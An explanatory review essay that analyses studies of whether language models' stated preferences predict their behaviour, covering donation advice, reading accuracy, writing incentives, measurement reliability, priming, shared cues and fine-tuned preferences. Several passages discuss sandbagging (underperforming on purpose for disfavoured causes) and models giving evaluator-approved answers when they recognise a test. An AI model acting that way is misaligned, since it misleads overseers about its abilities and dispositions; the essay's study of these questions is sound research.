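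All five models needed more attempts when the pair included entities they ranked low, but the size of the effect varied widely. The published regression for Model E implies that it took about 21 more attempts than for an average pair when both entities were one standard deviation below average, and about nine fewer when both were one standard deviation above. For Model A, the same calculation gives about one more attempt for the low-ranked pair and almost no reduction for the high-ranked pair. Model D refused about 1.3 million times, and 37% of its queries reached the limit without a valid answer.

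The reasons models gave for refusing also varied with preference. Slama and colleagues used a language model to sort the refusals into categories. In refusals involving entities in their least-preferred quarter, Models C, D and E called the choice a personal decision in 51% to 61% of cases and cited neutrality in 27% to 30%. For entities in their most-preferred quarter, they called it a personal decision in 96% to 99% of cases and cited neutrality in 1% to 2%.

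This shift suggests that controversy, rather than preference, could produce both the low ratings and the refusals. Models probably cite neutrality when an entity is controversial, and controversy may also lower the entity's score for positive impact. Slama and colleagues didn't measure how controversial the entities were, so their data can't rule this out.

### Accuracy on unrelated questions

BoolQ is a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about short passages. In the experiment, a user asks for help with the last question of an online competition and promises to donate the $1,000 prize to a named entity. The passage and question are unrelated to that entity. If a model's preferences influence how well it performs, it should answer slightly more questions correctly when the prize would go to an entity it ranks highly.

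The preferences Models B and C stated in separate queries did predict their behaviour, but the effect was small. Model C's accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.5% between its least- and most-preferred entities, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. The correlation can still be as high as .64 because a rank correlation reflects only the order of the scores. Since every entity came with the same questions, tiny differences can produce a fairly consistent order.

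Model D showed the opposite pattern, with a correlation of −.24 (p = .044) on the larger set of questions and −.29 (p = .014) on the smaller one. Only the second met the researchers' preregistered threshold of .025, which allows for testing two sets, but the correlations are nearly equal, so this difference matters little. The sets also aren't fully independent tests. They contain different questions but use the same 72 names, so anything incidental about a name that lowers accuracy, such as its length, would do so in both.

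Slama and colleagues had also decided in advance that an effect in two models would count as weak evidence that preferences generalise to performance, three as moderate and four or more as strong. They found an effect in two models, so the evidence was weak by this standard.

One control condition used the plain question, and in the other the user needed the money to support a family. Models B and C sometimes did better with an entity in the prompt than in either control, which suggests that naming any recipient may matter more than which recipient is named. Models D and E showed no such gain and sometimes did slightly worse.

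Refusals on BoolQ were just as mixed. The researchers asked 500 of the questions three times for each entity, again without the statement of compliance. Models A and B never refused. Model C refused more often when the prize would go to an entity it ranked low, and Model D when it would go to one it ranked high. Harder questions drew slightly more refusals, but the correlations were no stronger than −.09, so difficulty can't be the main cause. Model C also tended to object to cheating when it ranked the entity low. That objection applies equally whoever gets the prize, so it was probably not Model C's whole reason for refusing.

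Model D's results are hard to reconcile with a single preference that guides behaviour in general. Like the other models, it gave donation advice more readily for entities it ranked high, but it answered reading questions on their behalf less readily and slightly less accurately.

### Longer tasks

The last tests used agentic tasks, in which a model takes several steps using tools such as web search or a command line. Slama and colleagues chose 53 of the easiest tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 16 easy hacking challenges from Cybench. They told the model that the organisers would donate money according to how many tasks it solved. These runs are expensive, so the researchers used only each model's five most-preferred and five least-preferred entities, running each task five times per entity.

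No model showed a significant difference on either benchmark, but the experiment could only have detected a large one. Each model had 2,650 runs on GAIA and 800 on Cybench, divided equally between preferred and non-preferred entities. If the runs were independent and half of them succeeded, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about five percentage points on GAIA and ten on Cybench. The gap on BoolQ was under one point. Using the same tasks for both groups of entities improves the precision somewhat, but probably not enough to detect a gap that small.

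These results are therefore compatible with an effect as large as the one on BoolQ, or with no effect. Slama and colleagues also compared the benchmarks directly and found no sign that the effect of preference differed between them. The experiment doesn't show that the link weakens further as tasks get longer.

### Why the link might weaken with distance

Averaged over the five models, the correlation is about .97 for pairwise advice, .88 for dividing money, .73 for refusing to advise and .20 for reading accuracy. It gets weaker as the tasks become less like the preference question.

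Slama and colleagues offer two explanations. Training strongly rewards models for being helpful, and this may outweigh any preference when a task has a right answer that the user needs. Donation advice has no agreed right answer, so a model can follow its own ranking there without being unhelpful. Alternatively, the preferences may be shallow associations learned from text that produce a consistent ranking but have little influence on anything else.

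The explanations have different implications for safety. If helpfulness training suppresses preferences, they could reappear in ambiguous situations or in models with less of that training. If preferences are only shallow associations, they may never matter much, although the researchers say the effects might grow with scale. They think their own results probably reflect learned associations rather than the pursuit of a goal. Neither explanation accounts for Model D, which showed a reversed effect when it should have shown a small one or none.

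Slama and colleagues also stress that the experiment shows correlations and doesn't establish that preferences cause the behaviour. To test that, they suggest changing the context or using steering vectors, which alter a model's internal activity as it runs. In a revised abstract, they report the same pattern of results but add that they don't measure sandbagging directly. The study, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, is best read as a test of one precondition for sandbagging.

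Part of the decline may simply be noise. When measurements are unreliable, the correlation between them shrinks:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of statements × reliability of behaviour).

Reliability is 1 for a measurement without random error and 0 for pure noise. If the preference ratings were perfectly reliable and the accuracy scores had a reliability of 0.25, a true correlation of .8 would appear as .4. Accuracy scores that differ by less than a percentage point are likely to be much noisier than donation ratings, so some of the fall from .97 to .20 could be due to noise. The researchers could estimate how much by correlating each entity's accuracy on one set of questions with its accuracy on the other.

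BoolQ may also be poorly suited to detecting extra effort, because a model that answers "True" or "False" without reasoning can't try much harder for a cause it favours, though it could still try less hard for one it dislikes. A better test would use a task where extra effort is visible.

### Preferences as incentives

Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman looked for such tasks. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a LessWrong post about their experiment, they first tried standard science, mathematics and programming benchmarks. Telling models that the work was for a prestigious award and demanding their absolute best effort didn't improve scores. The same kind of encouragement did improve four kinds of writing: persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese.

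The main test in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used rankings fitted to seven models' pairwise choices among religions, animals, countries and policies. The models included GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The prompt told each model that it was competing with other writers and that, if its text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other, and the two versions were otherwise identical. Three other language models then judged which text was better without seeing the outcome.

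Like the BoolQ experiment, this one changes only who or what benefits from good work. It is a stricter test because the researchers could show separately that models are able to do better on its tasks. They ran three further comparisons with the same judges. The table gives the percentage of decided comparisons that the first-named version won, so 50% means no difference.

| Comparison | Essays | Grant abstracts | Failure reports | Translations | All tasks |
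|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Urged to make a great effort, or not | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

Urging the model to try hard reliably improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while offering a high-ranked outcome did so in none. Texts written for high-ranked outcomes were no better (48.6%) than those written for a children's hospital without the encouragement. The encouraged texts easily beat that same baseline, so the models were capable of better writing. Letting the models reason first did not change the result in the essay task.

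The text of the essays shows the same pattern. The encouragement made essays about 17 words longer, with more unusual words and deeper arguments, while a high-ranked outcome changed their length by less than a word. Encouragement moved 88.1% of the 59 tracked features in the direction the judges favoured, while high-ranked outcomes moved 52.5% that way, which is about what chance would produce.

This means a lack of room for effort can't fully explain the weak link with performance. There could still be a small effect, because the 95% confidence interval for high-ranked outcomes runs from 48.7% to 53.6%. The judges also decided only 3,865 of the 8,400 comparisons, and the rest ended in ties, so a difference as small as Model C's on BoolQ could easily be missed. The paper's statement that these preferences "affirmatively do not serve as behavioral incentives" is therefore a little too strong.

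The choice of outcomes also limits the conclusion. In three of the four domains, every outcome is a life saved. The lowest-ranked animal outcomes include saving one cockroach or one jellyfish, which a model may rank as trivial but has no reason to oppose. The comparison is therefore between a very good outcome and a less good one, and a helpful model might do its best writing for either.

Policies are different, because all the models gave very low rankings to some they may actually oppose, such as a nationwide ban on abortion. In the tenth of comparisons with the widest gap in preference, the text for the high-ranked outcome won 57.3% of the time. According to the forum post, this advantage came entirely from policies and seemed to reflect worse writing for the low-ranked ones. That looks like a preference influencing behaviour, but it is one group out of ten, which the researchers noticed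 after the fact, and a wider gap didn't reliably predict a win across all the comparisons.

The worse writing for harmful outcomes raises a similar question. The researchers treat harmfulness as a separate cue because they chose outcomes that models have probably been trained to reject, such as research on bioweapons aimed at ethnic groups. They didn't ask the models to rank these outcomes, but a model would presumably put bioweapons at the bottom, in which case the worse writing agrees with its preferences as well as its training. The clearest result is that, among broadly acceptable outcomes, models don't work harder for the ones they rank higher.

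Readers of the post raised two objections, one of which was that the models could tell the competition was fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes changed the writing in the same kind of prompt, and that the models' written reasoning showed belief in the competition far more often than suspicion. This is a fair answer for the models tested, but a model might doubt that a prize of 1,000 lives is real and still avoid anything that mentions bioweapons.

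Another reader cited *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) as evidence that preferences do drive behaviour, because the models' reported motivation matches the tasks they choose. In that study's choice experiment, a model sees two tasks, picks one and does it. The reply was that a model's report of how much it likes a task may be a prediction of how well it will do, whereas Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and changed only the reward.

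The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because choosing between two tasks is close to saying which one is more motivating, much as recommending a charity is close to saying which does more good. *Motivation in Large Language Models* tests execution separately, by assigning each task and having a judge rate the answer on seven dimensions, including effort. Those ratings would be the ones to compare with Zhou and Ackerman's results. But the model also reports its motivation after completing the task, so the answer it has just written could influence the report.

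### Predicting one kind of behaviour from another

Researchers can test whether a model's behaviour in one setting predicts its behaviour in another without using stated preferences. *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* (Hua, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used 43,960 questions from an earlier dataset that each set two values against each other. An automated grader had scored how strongly each model's reply expressed each value. The 3,302 values range from copyright respect to "dramatic craft".

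The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each value a strength θ and predicts

P(value 1 beats value 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(θ₂ − θ₁)).

The analysis included a term for questions whose wording favoured one side. For GPT-4.1-mini, dramatic craft has a strength of 1.71 and narrative restraint −0.02, so dramatic craft should win about 85% of the time when the wording is neutral. For Grok-4, the strengths are 3.69 and −3.41, so dramatic craft should almost always win.

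On questions not used to fit them, the rankings predicted the winner 88.1% of the time for Grok-4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 62.4% for o4-mini. Guessing would give 50%. By this measure, some models barely have a general ranking of values, even when the new questions are of the same kind as the old ones. Zhou and Ackerman's rankings were much more accurate, but they predicted only choices between two outcomes, not the content of whole replies.

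Hua and colleagues then tested the rankings in a setting less like the original one. Petri, an automated auditing tool from Anthropic, held longer conversations with four models and scored which of two values they expressed more. The rankings predicted the result better than chance for most of the models. This evidence is encouraging but limited. The test covered only 20 pairs of values, with four conversations each, and the researchers chose pairs on which they expected clear preferences. They also wrote the auditor's descriptions of the values using questions from the original dataset, so the new conversations may have resembled the old ones more than ordinary use would.

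Mentioning a value that a model ranked highly generally didn't make it more willing to comply with requests it might refuse. The researchers tested this by writing ten such requests, making versions that mentioned the value, and having Claude generate more. The exception was Grok-4 on the generated requests (p = 0.02), which the researchers say could be noise.

The test was fairly weak, though. In one request, the user asks for reasons why women are terrible drivers and mentions a calculus exam, which the researchers included to appeal to Grok-4's high ranking of academic excellence. Complying does nothing for academic excellence, so even a strong preference for it would give the model no reason to comply.

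In economic games, the questions and the behaviour are much closer. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses models' answers to elicitation questions to estimate how much weight they give to their own payoff, their partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. It then predicts the outcome of each game's last round from these estimates, since a model doesn't have to plan for later rounds at that point. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff, while the errors for partners and the environment varied by game and model. The questions and the games involve the same four considerations, so a close match in subject matter doesn't guarantee that stated preferences will predict behaviour.

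## What can separate queries not rule out?

Separate queries remove any effect of the earlier question and answer, so in the equation for behaviour, k is zero and the questionnaire adds nothing to c. But the two prompts may still share names, wording or format instructions, which can produce the same response in each query. The two answers will then agree even if the model has no preference that would show in any other behaviour.

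A model may have a real preference even if its stated preferences and behaviour are only weakly linked across separate queries. The measurements may have been noisy, or the preference may appear only in some settings.

### What the two prompts still share

The preference and donation prompts that Slama and colleagues used are nearly the same question. Both include a request for a "reasonable" choice and end with an unfinished sentence for the model to complete, about either which entity has the most positive impact or which one the user should donate to. The researchers also made the model begin both replies with a statement of compliance. The text just before the answer is therefore nearly the same in the two queries. The reading questions share much less with the preference question, mainly the entity's name, and their answers are "True" or "False".

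The stated preferences predicted donation advice far better than they predicted reading accuracy. Shared wording between the preference questions and the donation questions would produce this pattern, but so would a real preference that is outweighed by helpfulness training when a question has a right answer.

The separate queries in the experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues also shared more than their temperature, seed and system prompt. The questionnaire for the card game and the game itself both explain, in almost the same words, how many cards the model can turn over and what a loss card does. The questionnaire for sycophancy tells the model that it will be presented with moral dilemmas and asked whether it agrees with the user's answers, although the paper states that the questionnaire gives no indication that a task will follow. This overlap evidently wasn't enough to make the model's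 answers match its behaviour, since the correlation for sycophancy in separate queries was close to zero.

Personas are a stronger shared cue. In the persona runs, the same character description came before both the questionnaire and the task. One of the 30 characters is a makeup artist who gives honest and detailed product reviews. If a model playing her says she reports her confidence carefully and then does so, the description may have produced both responses. When a study links self-reports to later behaviour only through matching personas, Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that any agreement reflects a stable disposition, but the shared description could explain it equally well.

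### A preference for short names

Models habitually favour options with certain superficial features. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of numbers, baby names and fictional cities, where neither option was better. They asked which option the model preferred, using 50 paraphrases of the question. All five models chose the larger number in 70% to 79% of comparisons. Four chose a name that starts with a vowel over one that doesn't about 75% of the time.

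Position mattered too, at least for one model. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever baby name came first 82% of the time, while the other models were between 51% and 57%. If Haiku's choices were otherwise random, two separate queries with the names in the same order would give matching answers with probability

0.82² + 0.18² = 0.70.

Reversing the order in one of the queries would reduce this to 0.30. Researchers can remove the order cue by showing every pair equally often in both orders, but they can't remove cues from the sound or length of a name this way.

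A hypothetical Model N has no information about charities. Whenever a prompt asks it to favour one of two names, it picks the shorter one 95% of the time. (Real models show a milder version of this habit. Blumer and colleagues found that they tended to avoid longer city names.) If separate queries ask Model N which charity it prefers and which one a user should support, its answers will match 90.5% of the time, the same rate as for Model L, which has a real ranking of the charities.

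Ratings based on many choices make such a habit look stronger. Suppose Model N went through Slama and colleagues' procedure, with 72 names of different lengths and five rounds of comparisons. Its preference ratings and donation ratings would correlate at more than .99. If it picked the shorter name only 75% of the time, two of its answers about the same pair of names would match only 62.5% of the time, but the ratings would still correlate at about .97 because the random choices largely cancel out over 355 comparisons per name. A correlation of .94 to .98, as in the real study, therefore doesn't require a strong tendency in each choice.

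Model N's habit of choosing short names comes from training and appears in every session, so it could be called a preference for short names. But it isn't a preference between charities, and it wouldn't affect behaviour that involves no choice between names. Model N would answer reading questions equally well whichever charity benefited. If the prompt described what each charity does without naming it, the model's advice would match its earlier answers only half the time.

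Name length is an unlikely explanation for the real results. All five models refused donation advice more often when a pair included low-ranked entities, which a habit of picking short names doesn't explain. Slama and colleagues also showed that alphabetical order was almost unrelated to the preference ratings. That check covers only one superficial feature, though, and outside readers can't test others because the published prompts replace the entities with placeholders.

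### When the model recognises a test

The two prompts may also both look like tests. Suppose a model recognises this and each time picks the answer that evaluators would probably approve of. Its statements and behaviour will agree, in separate queries as well as in one session, because the same ranking by approval determines both. The results would not distinguish this model from one that acts on its own preferences, since the difference would appear only when the model believed a request was real.

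Slama and colleagues acknowledge that models may have inferred that the prompts came from researchers, and say it's unclear how this would have affected the results. Some prompts do look artificial. In one, a user who has just won $100,000 in a lottery asks for the donations as a Python dictionary, without commentary, so that a program can process it.

Kocielnik and colleagues often told the model that it was taking part in a study, both in the questionnaires and in the instructions for the card game and the moral dilemmas, so it didn't have to infer this. However, the published task prompts for honesty and implicit bias don't mention a study, and those two tasks had the strongest links with self-reports in separate queries (+0.53 and −0.66). The links were weakest for sycophancy and risk, where both prompts mentioned a study. So telling a model that it is in a study doesn't by itself make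 its behaviour match what it says. But this compares only four very different tasks, and a model may recognise a list of words to sort as a test without being told.

Recognising a test can also weaken agreement. A model might treat a questionnaire as a test and give an approved answer, then treat the task as an ordinary request and act differently. Researchers could check for both effects by making the task look more or less like a test while keeping the preference question the same. For example, they could compare the standard donation prompt with a rambling email that asks for advice about the same two charities and sets no format for the reply. A change in the advice would show that the result depends on how the request looks, though test recognition would be only one possible reason.

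### When separate queries miss a real preference

Researchers who correlate repeated runs of one model have to decide which self-report to pair with which behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues matched runs that had the same temperature, seed and system prompt. A seed fixes the random draws for a given prompt, but using the same draws for a questionnaire and a card game doesn't connect the two in any meaningful way, so matching seeds doesn't put the model in the same state for both.

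Openness scores on the personality questionnaire were almost uncorrelated between sessions with matched settings. Answers about intention were more consistent, partly because the three system prompts shifted the models' attitudes in the same way each time. The sessions therefore agreed most where text included in both queries influenced the answers. If a model's preference is so stable that the settings hardly affect it, a correlation across settings will barely detect it.

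A real preference may also appear in one setting and not in another. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to compare 15 countries on six traits, such as which country has the more interesting culture. The question either stood alone or was part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The researchers compared every pair of settings for each model and trait, and the choices changed significantly in 37% of the 300 comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices changed most often, in 33 of its 60 comparisons, and Llama 3.1 8B's least often, in 15. Changing the setting affected the choices far more than paraphrasing the prompt or changing the temperature did.

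Each choice was repeated 20 times in each setting, so these changes are not just random variation. A study that asked for preferences with the bare question and measured behaviour in Reddit posts could therefore find a weak link between the two, even if the model's choices were reproducible in both settings. That would show that answers to the bare question predict choices in the posts poorly, but not that the model chooses at random when it writes them.

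### Correcting for noise

The earlier formula for how random error weakens a correlation follows from a few assumptions. *Understanding Measurement Precision from a Regression Perspective* (2024) defines the reliability of a measurement as the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the observed scores. Here the true score is the part that depends on the underlying state, without the random error. Suppose that

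observed statement = true statement score + error

observed behaviour = true behaviour score + error.

If the two errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, they add nothing to the covariance of statements and behaviour. But they do increase the variance of both measurements. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so it shrinks:

r observed = r true × √(reliability of statements × reliability of behaviour).

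*Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (Moss, 2019) traces the rule for reversing this loss of correlation to Charles Spearman in 1904. The rule is to divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. It suits separate queries better than a single session, where an accidental answer can influence the behaviour, so that the two errors are correlated.

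The consistencies that Kocielnik and colleagues report between one session and separate queries show how the calculation works. If these figures were reliabilities, the square root of their product would set a ceiling on the observed correlation between statements and behaviour, which would reach it only if the true correlation were perfect:

| Task | Consistency of self-reports | Consistency of behaviour | Ceiling | Observed in separate queries | Corrected |
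|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .81 | .45 | .60 | .53 | .88 |
| Risk | .23 | .41 | .31 | .12 | .39 |
| Implicit bias | .52 | .98 | .71 | −.66 | −.92 |
| Sycophancy | .59 | −.02 | none | −.07 | none |

For honesty, √(.81 × .45) is about .60, so the observed .53 would be close to the highest value possible with these measurements. For risk, the highest possible value is only .31, so the observed .12 would reflect a moderate true correlation of about .39 rather than almost none. For sycophancy, the formula gives no answer because the product is negative.

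These figures only illustrate the method. Each consistency figure compares a run with the questionnaire in the context to one without it, so priming can lower the figure even if the measurement contains little noise. Scoring behaviour by policy distorts it further. Averaging across models is also a problem, because the three models with the strongest link for honesty had correlations of at least .86 in separate queries, well above the ceiling that was supposed to apply to every model.

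To measure reliability properly, the researchers would have to give each questionnaire and each task at least twice under the same conditions, in separate queries. Kocielnik and colleagues do report how well the items within a questionnaire agreed, and note that agreement was lower for the card game, where the link with behaviour was also weak. But this is a poor substitute for repeating the tests, because the model writes its ratings one after another in the same reply, so an early rating can influence the later ones and make the items agree more than they should.

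Correction also becomes unstable when reliability is low, because it means dividing by a small and uncertain number. In simulations from *Measured or Real?* (2026), a paper on measurements made by language models, the corrected correlation fell outside the possible range of −1 to 1 in over 60% of runs when the reliability was 0.1. The paper proposes a procedure that makes no correction in such cases.

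Taking more measurements is safer. If the errors in repeated runs are independent, the average of K runs has a reliability of

K × reliability of one run / (1 + (K − 1) × reliability of one run).

Averaging ten runs would raise a reliability of .23 to about .75. It would not remove the effect of shared cues, because a cue that appears in every run becomes part of the true score. Model N's ratings would be almost perfectly reliable.

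### One task under five conditions

To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to run the same task several times and change what comes before it. Suppose she has 500 pairs of charities, each with one animal charity and one literacy charity. She first asks the model in separate queries which charity in each pair it prefers, and records the answers. The question opens with a sentence about neglected animals, so it is slightly slanted. She then asks for donation advice on every pair under five conditions:

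- **No questionnaire.** The model sees only the request for advice.
- **Unrelated questionnaire.** The model first answers questions about train timetables, in the same format as the preference question.
- **Real questionnaire.** The transcript first shows the preference question and the answer the model gave when asked separately.
- **Reversed answer.** The transcript shows the same question, but with the other charity as the model's answer.
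- **Reworded, in a separate query.** The request for advice stands alone, describes the charities without naming them and reads like an ordinary email.

Using the recorded answers throughout makes the conditions comparable. For each condition, the researcher calculates the correlation between the advice and the recorded answers, and the share of advice that favours the animal charity.

Models P, L and N can stand for priming by the answer, a latent preference and a shared cue. Priming by the question needs a fourth, Model Q, which has no preference but favours the animal charity 80% of the time after any question that mentions neglected animals. Otherwise it chooses at random. For simplicity, suppose that L ranks the animal charity higher in half the pairs, and that in half of them the animal charity has the shorter name. Each cell in the table gives the correlation, then the share of advice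 in favour of animals:

| Condition | Priming by the question (Q) | Priming by the answer (P) | Shared cue (N) | Latent preference (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questionnaire | 0; 50% | 0; 50% | .81; 50% | .81; 50% |
| Unrelated questionnaire | 0; 50% | 0; 50% | .81; 50% | .81; 50% |
| Real questionnaire | 0; 80% | .80; 50% | .81; 50% | .81; 50% |
| Reversed answer | 0; 80% | −.80; 50% | .81; 50% | .81; 50% |
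| Reworded, in a separate query | 0; 50% | 0; 50% | 0; 50% | .81; 50% |

Researchers can't tell a shared cue from a latent preference using separate queries that keep the original wording, because both give identical results until the request is reworded. Priming by the question, by contrast, changes the average advice whichever answer the transcript shows, and priming by the answer makes the correlation change sign when the researcher reverses the answer.

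None of the four explanations predicts that the unrelated questionnaire will change the advice. If it does, the cause would be the act of answering questions or the extra text in the context. The researcher should then use the unrelated questionnaire, rather than no questionnaire, as the baseline for the real one.

The design also works for a mixture, such as a model that acts like P on 40% of the pairs, like N on 20% and like L on 40%. Its correlations would be .81 after the real questionnaire, .17 with the reversed answer, .49 with no questionnaire and .32 with the reworded request. Half the gap between .81 and .17 is .32, which measures the influence of the answer. The fall from .49 to .32 comes from the shared cue, and the remaining .32 from the latent preference. A researcher who used only the real questionnaire would find .81 and conclude that the model was just like L. With 500 pairs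 in each condition, the full design would have about an 80% chance of detecting the shared cue's contribution, which is the smallest of the three.

Kocielnik and colleagues ran versions of some of these conditions, with no questionnaire, a personality questionnaire or the questionnaire about the task, but they didn't reverse any answers or reword the task. The donation experiment by Slama and colleagues corresponds to the condition without a questionnaire, so its high correlations rule out models like P but not models like N.

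A model may reject a reversed answer because it would never have given that answer itself. In earlier experiments, models often abandoned planted answers that were clearly wrong. A small effect of reversal therefore doesn't prove that the model's real answers have no influence. Researchers could separately analyse pairs where the model's preference varies between queries, since it could plausibly have given either answer.

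The reworded request is harder to get right. A light paraphrase may leave the cue in place. Blumer and colleagues found that small changes to a question could strengthen or weaken a model's habits, often for no reason they could identify, so one paraphrase may remove a cue that another keeps. A larger change can introduce a new cue. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave models two logically equivalent versions of a scenario, and the share of responses choosing one option rose from 4.3% to 68.8%. A researcher who used two such versions might conclude that the model had no preference.

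She should therefore use several rewordings and repeat each one to see whether the advice is consistent with itself. If it isn't, noise may explain the lower correlation. Once she has found consistent advice, she can change one thing at a time. She could rename the charities but keep their descriptions to test for a cue in the names, or keep the names and descriptions but move the request into a news article to test whether the preference depends on the setting.

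## Can trained-in preferences or a model's internal activity settle the matter?

In the five-condition experiment, the researcher has to infer the model's preference from the conditions in which its statements and behaviour still agree. Researchers can try to get closer to the preference in two other ways. They can install one by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples, and then ask the model about it, or they can look for the preference in the numbers a model computes as it runs.

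Researchers can answer the priming objection for preferences they fine-tune into a model, but probably not for the ones it already has. Studies have found patterns of internal activity that predict and change models' choices, but these patterns also respond to the prompt, so finding one doesn't show that a preference is lasting.

### A preference with a known answer

A researcher decides what the model should prefer and trains it on examples of choices that follow this preference, without ever describing the preference in words. She then asks the model what it prefers in a new session that contains none of the examples. Priming can't explain a correct answer, because nothing in the session reveals the preference.

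In the earlier equation, B = c + aT + kS + noise, the researcher now sets the latent preference T instead of inferring it.

Betley, Bao and colleagues introduced this approach in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They trained models to consistently pick either the risky or the safe option in a variety of invented scenarios, without labelling the options as risky or safe, according to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025). A model might, for instance, learn to choose a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model trained on risky choices answered "Risk-seeking" when asked to describe its predisposition in choosing between lotteries.

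In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the risk experiment on Gemma 2 9B, an open model. They asked it whether it preferred risk or safety, how it thought it had been fine-tuned, and how risk-seeking it was from 0 to 100. They scored every reply as consistent with the model's training. A model trained to write insecure code described this correctly in 85% of replies. The figures were 66% and 56% for models trained to manipulate someone into saying a particular word.

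Asking a model to choose between "risk" and "safety" is still a coarse test of whether it can report its preferences. A harder test would require answers that the model is unlikely to guess.

### Random preferences for a hundred characters

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of decision. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options always differed on the same five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area. For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100. The character chose the option with the higher score:

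score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅,

where x is the option's value on an attribute and w is the weight. A negative weight on ceiling height means that Macbeth likes low ceilings.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character. The training data never included the attribute weights. To find out what the models had learned, the researchers collected 50 new choices per character, each in a separate query, and estimated the weights that best explained them. In other queries, they showed the models pairs of options and asked how heavily the models were weighting each attribute, without letting them state a choice. They averaged ten of these reports per character.

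| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Installed weights and weights used in new choices | .84 | .87 |
| Reported weights and weights used | .54 | .50 |
| The original model's reports and the weights the fine-tuned model used | .10 | −.01 |
| Reported weights and weights used, after training on correct reports | .74 | .75 |

The third row is the main control. If the trained models' reports had reflected only what most people want from a condo, the original versions' reports should have matched the new weights about as well, but they were almost unrelated to them. Random weights also rule out most of the shared cues discussed earlier. For example, the name Macbeth appears in both the choice and the report, but before training it gives no information about whether he likes high ceilings.

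For the fourth row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The improvement shows that models may contain more information about an installed preference than they report when first asked.

The gap between the first two rows helps interpret other studies. The models had learned the weights well enough to act on them, yet GPT-4o's reports accounted for only about 29% of the variation in its weights (.54²). So even when a strong preference certainly exists, one might expect a moderate correlation between stated preferences and behaviour measured in separate queries.

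But these preferences belonged to characters. The prompts told the model to imagine being Macbeth, and a model that has learned how Macbeth chooses may be able to describe him much as it would anyone else whose choices appeared in its training data. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. They note that training on choices could also have disposed the models to give matching reports.

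The experiment also covered preferences that had not been trained in, using 100 new characters. Before the training on reports, the correlation between the weights the model reported and those it used was .46 for GPT-4o and .40 for GPT-4o mini. Afterwards, the correlations were .71 and .70. These preferences are the closest in the experiment to ordinary ones, but their weights were not random. Common sense may suggest what Jean Valjean would want from a cereal, and it may guide both the choice and the report. Asking a different model to guess the weights would show how much of the agreement comes from common sense.

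Trained-in preferences could also help measure priming. A researcher could train a model on a random ranking of charities, then ask for its preference and its advice in one session. Because she knows the ranking, she could use one regression to estimate both the influence of the preference, a, and that of the earlier statement, k. The model won't learn the intended ranking perfectly, so she would have to use the ranking it follows in separate queries. Otherwise she could mistake part of what the model learned for an effect of its statement.

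### One change behind both choice and report

At each layer, or stage of its computation, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Wang and colleagues examined how fine-tuning Gemma 3 12B on risky or safe choices altered its activations. They used LoRA, a method that keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small add-on, which they restricted to one layer. The add-on shifted the activations in almost the same direction on a training example and on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar.

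Fine-tuning had therefore done little more than add a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector. Wang and colleagues then trained a vector directly on the choices, without the add-on. The model with this vector also described itself correctly, though the vector's training included no self-descriptions. They suggest that the original model already represents concepts such as risk, and that training finds a vector that strengthens the concept wherever the model uses it.

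This is a clear case of what Kocielnik and colleagues call common-cause coupling, because one internal change shapes both the choices and the statements, with no shared text between them.

It is less clear that the model's self-reports come from introspection. A vector that strengthens the idea of risk might make the model answer "risk" to any question that offers the word, including one about what accountants prefer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* argues that the self-reports require privileged access to the model's own internals, and treats the steering vector result as a sign of an introspective mechanism. Asking the same model about other people's preferences would help decide between these explanations. The choice between them makes no difference to the priming objection, because the report would come from training under either one.

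Bozoukov and colleagues found that a single vector recovered nearly all of the self-reports about insecure code as well. But the vectors for risk and for code were almost unrelated, and each produced correct reports about the other subject in only 10% to 22% of replies. The models seem to have learned to describe each preference separately, without gaining a general ability to report preferences.

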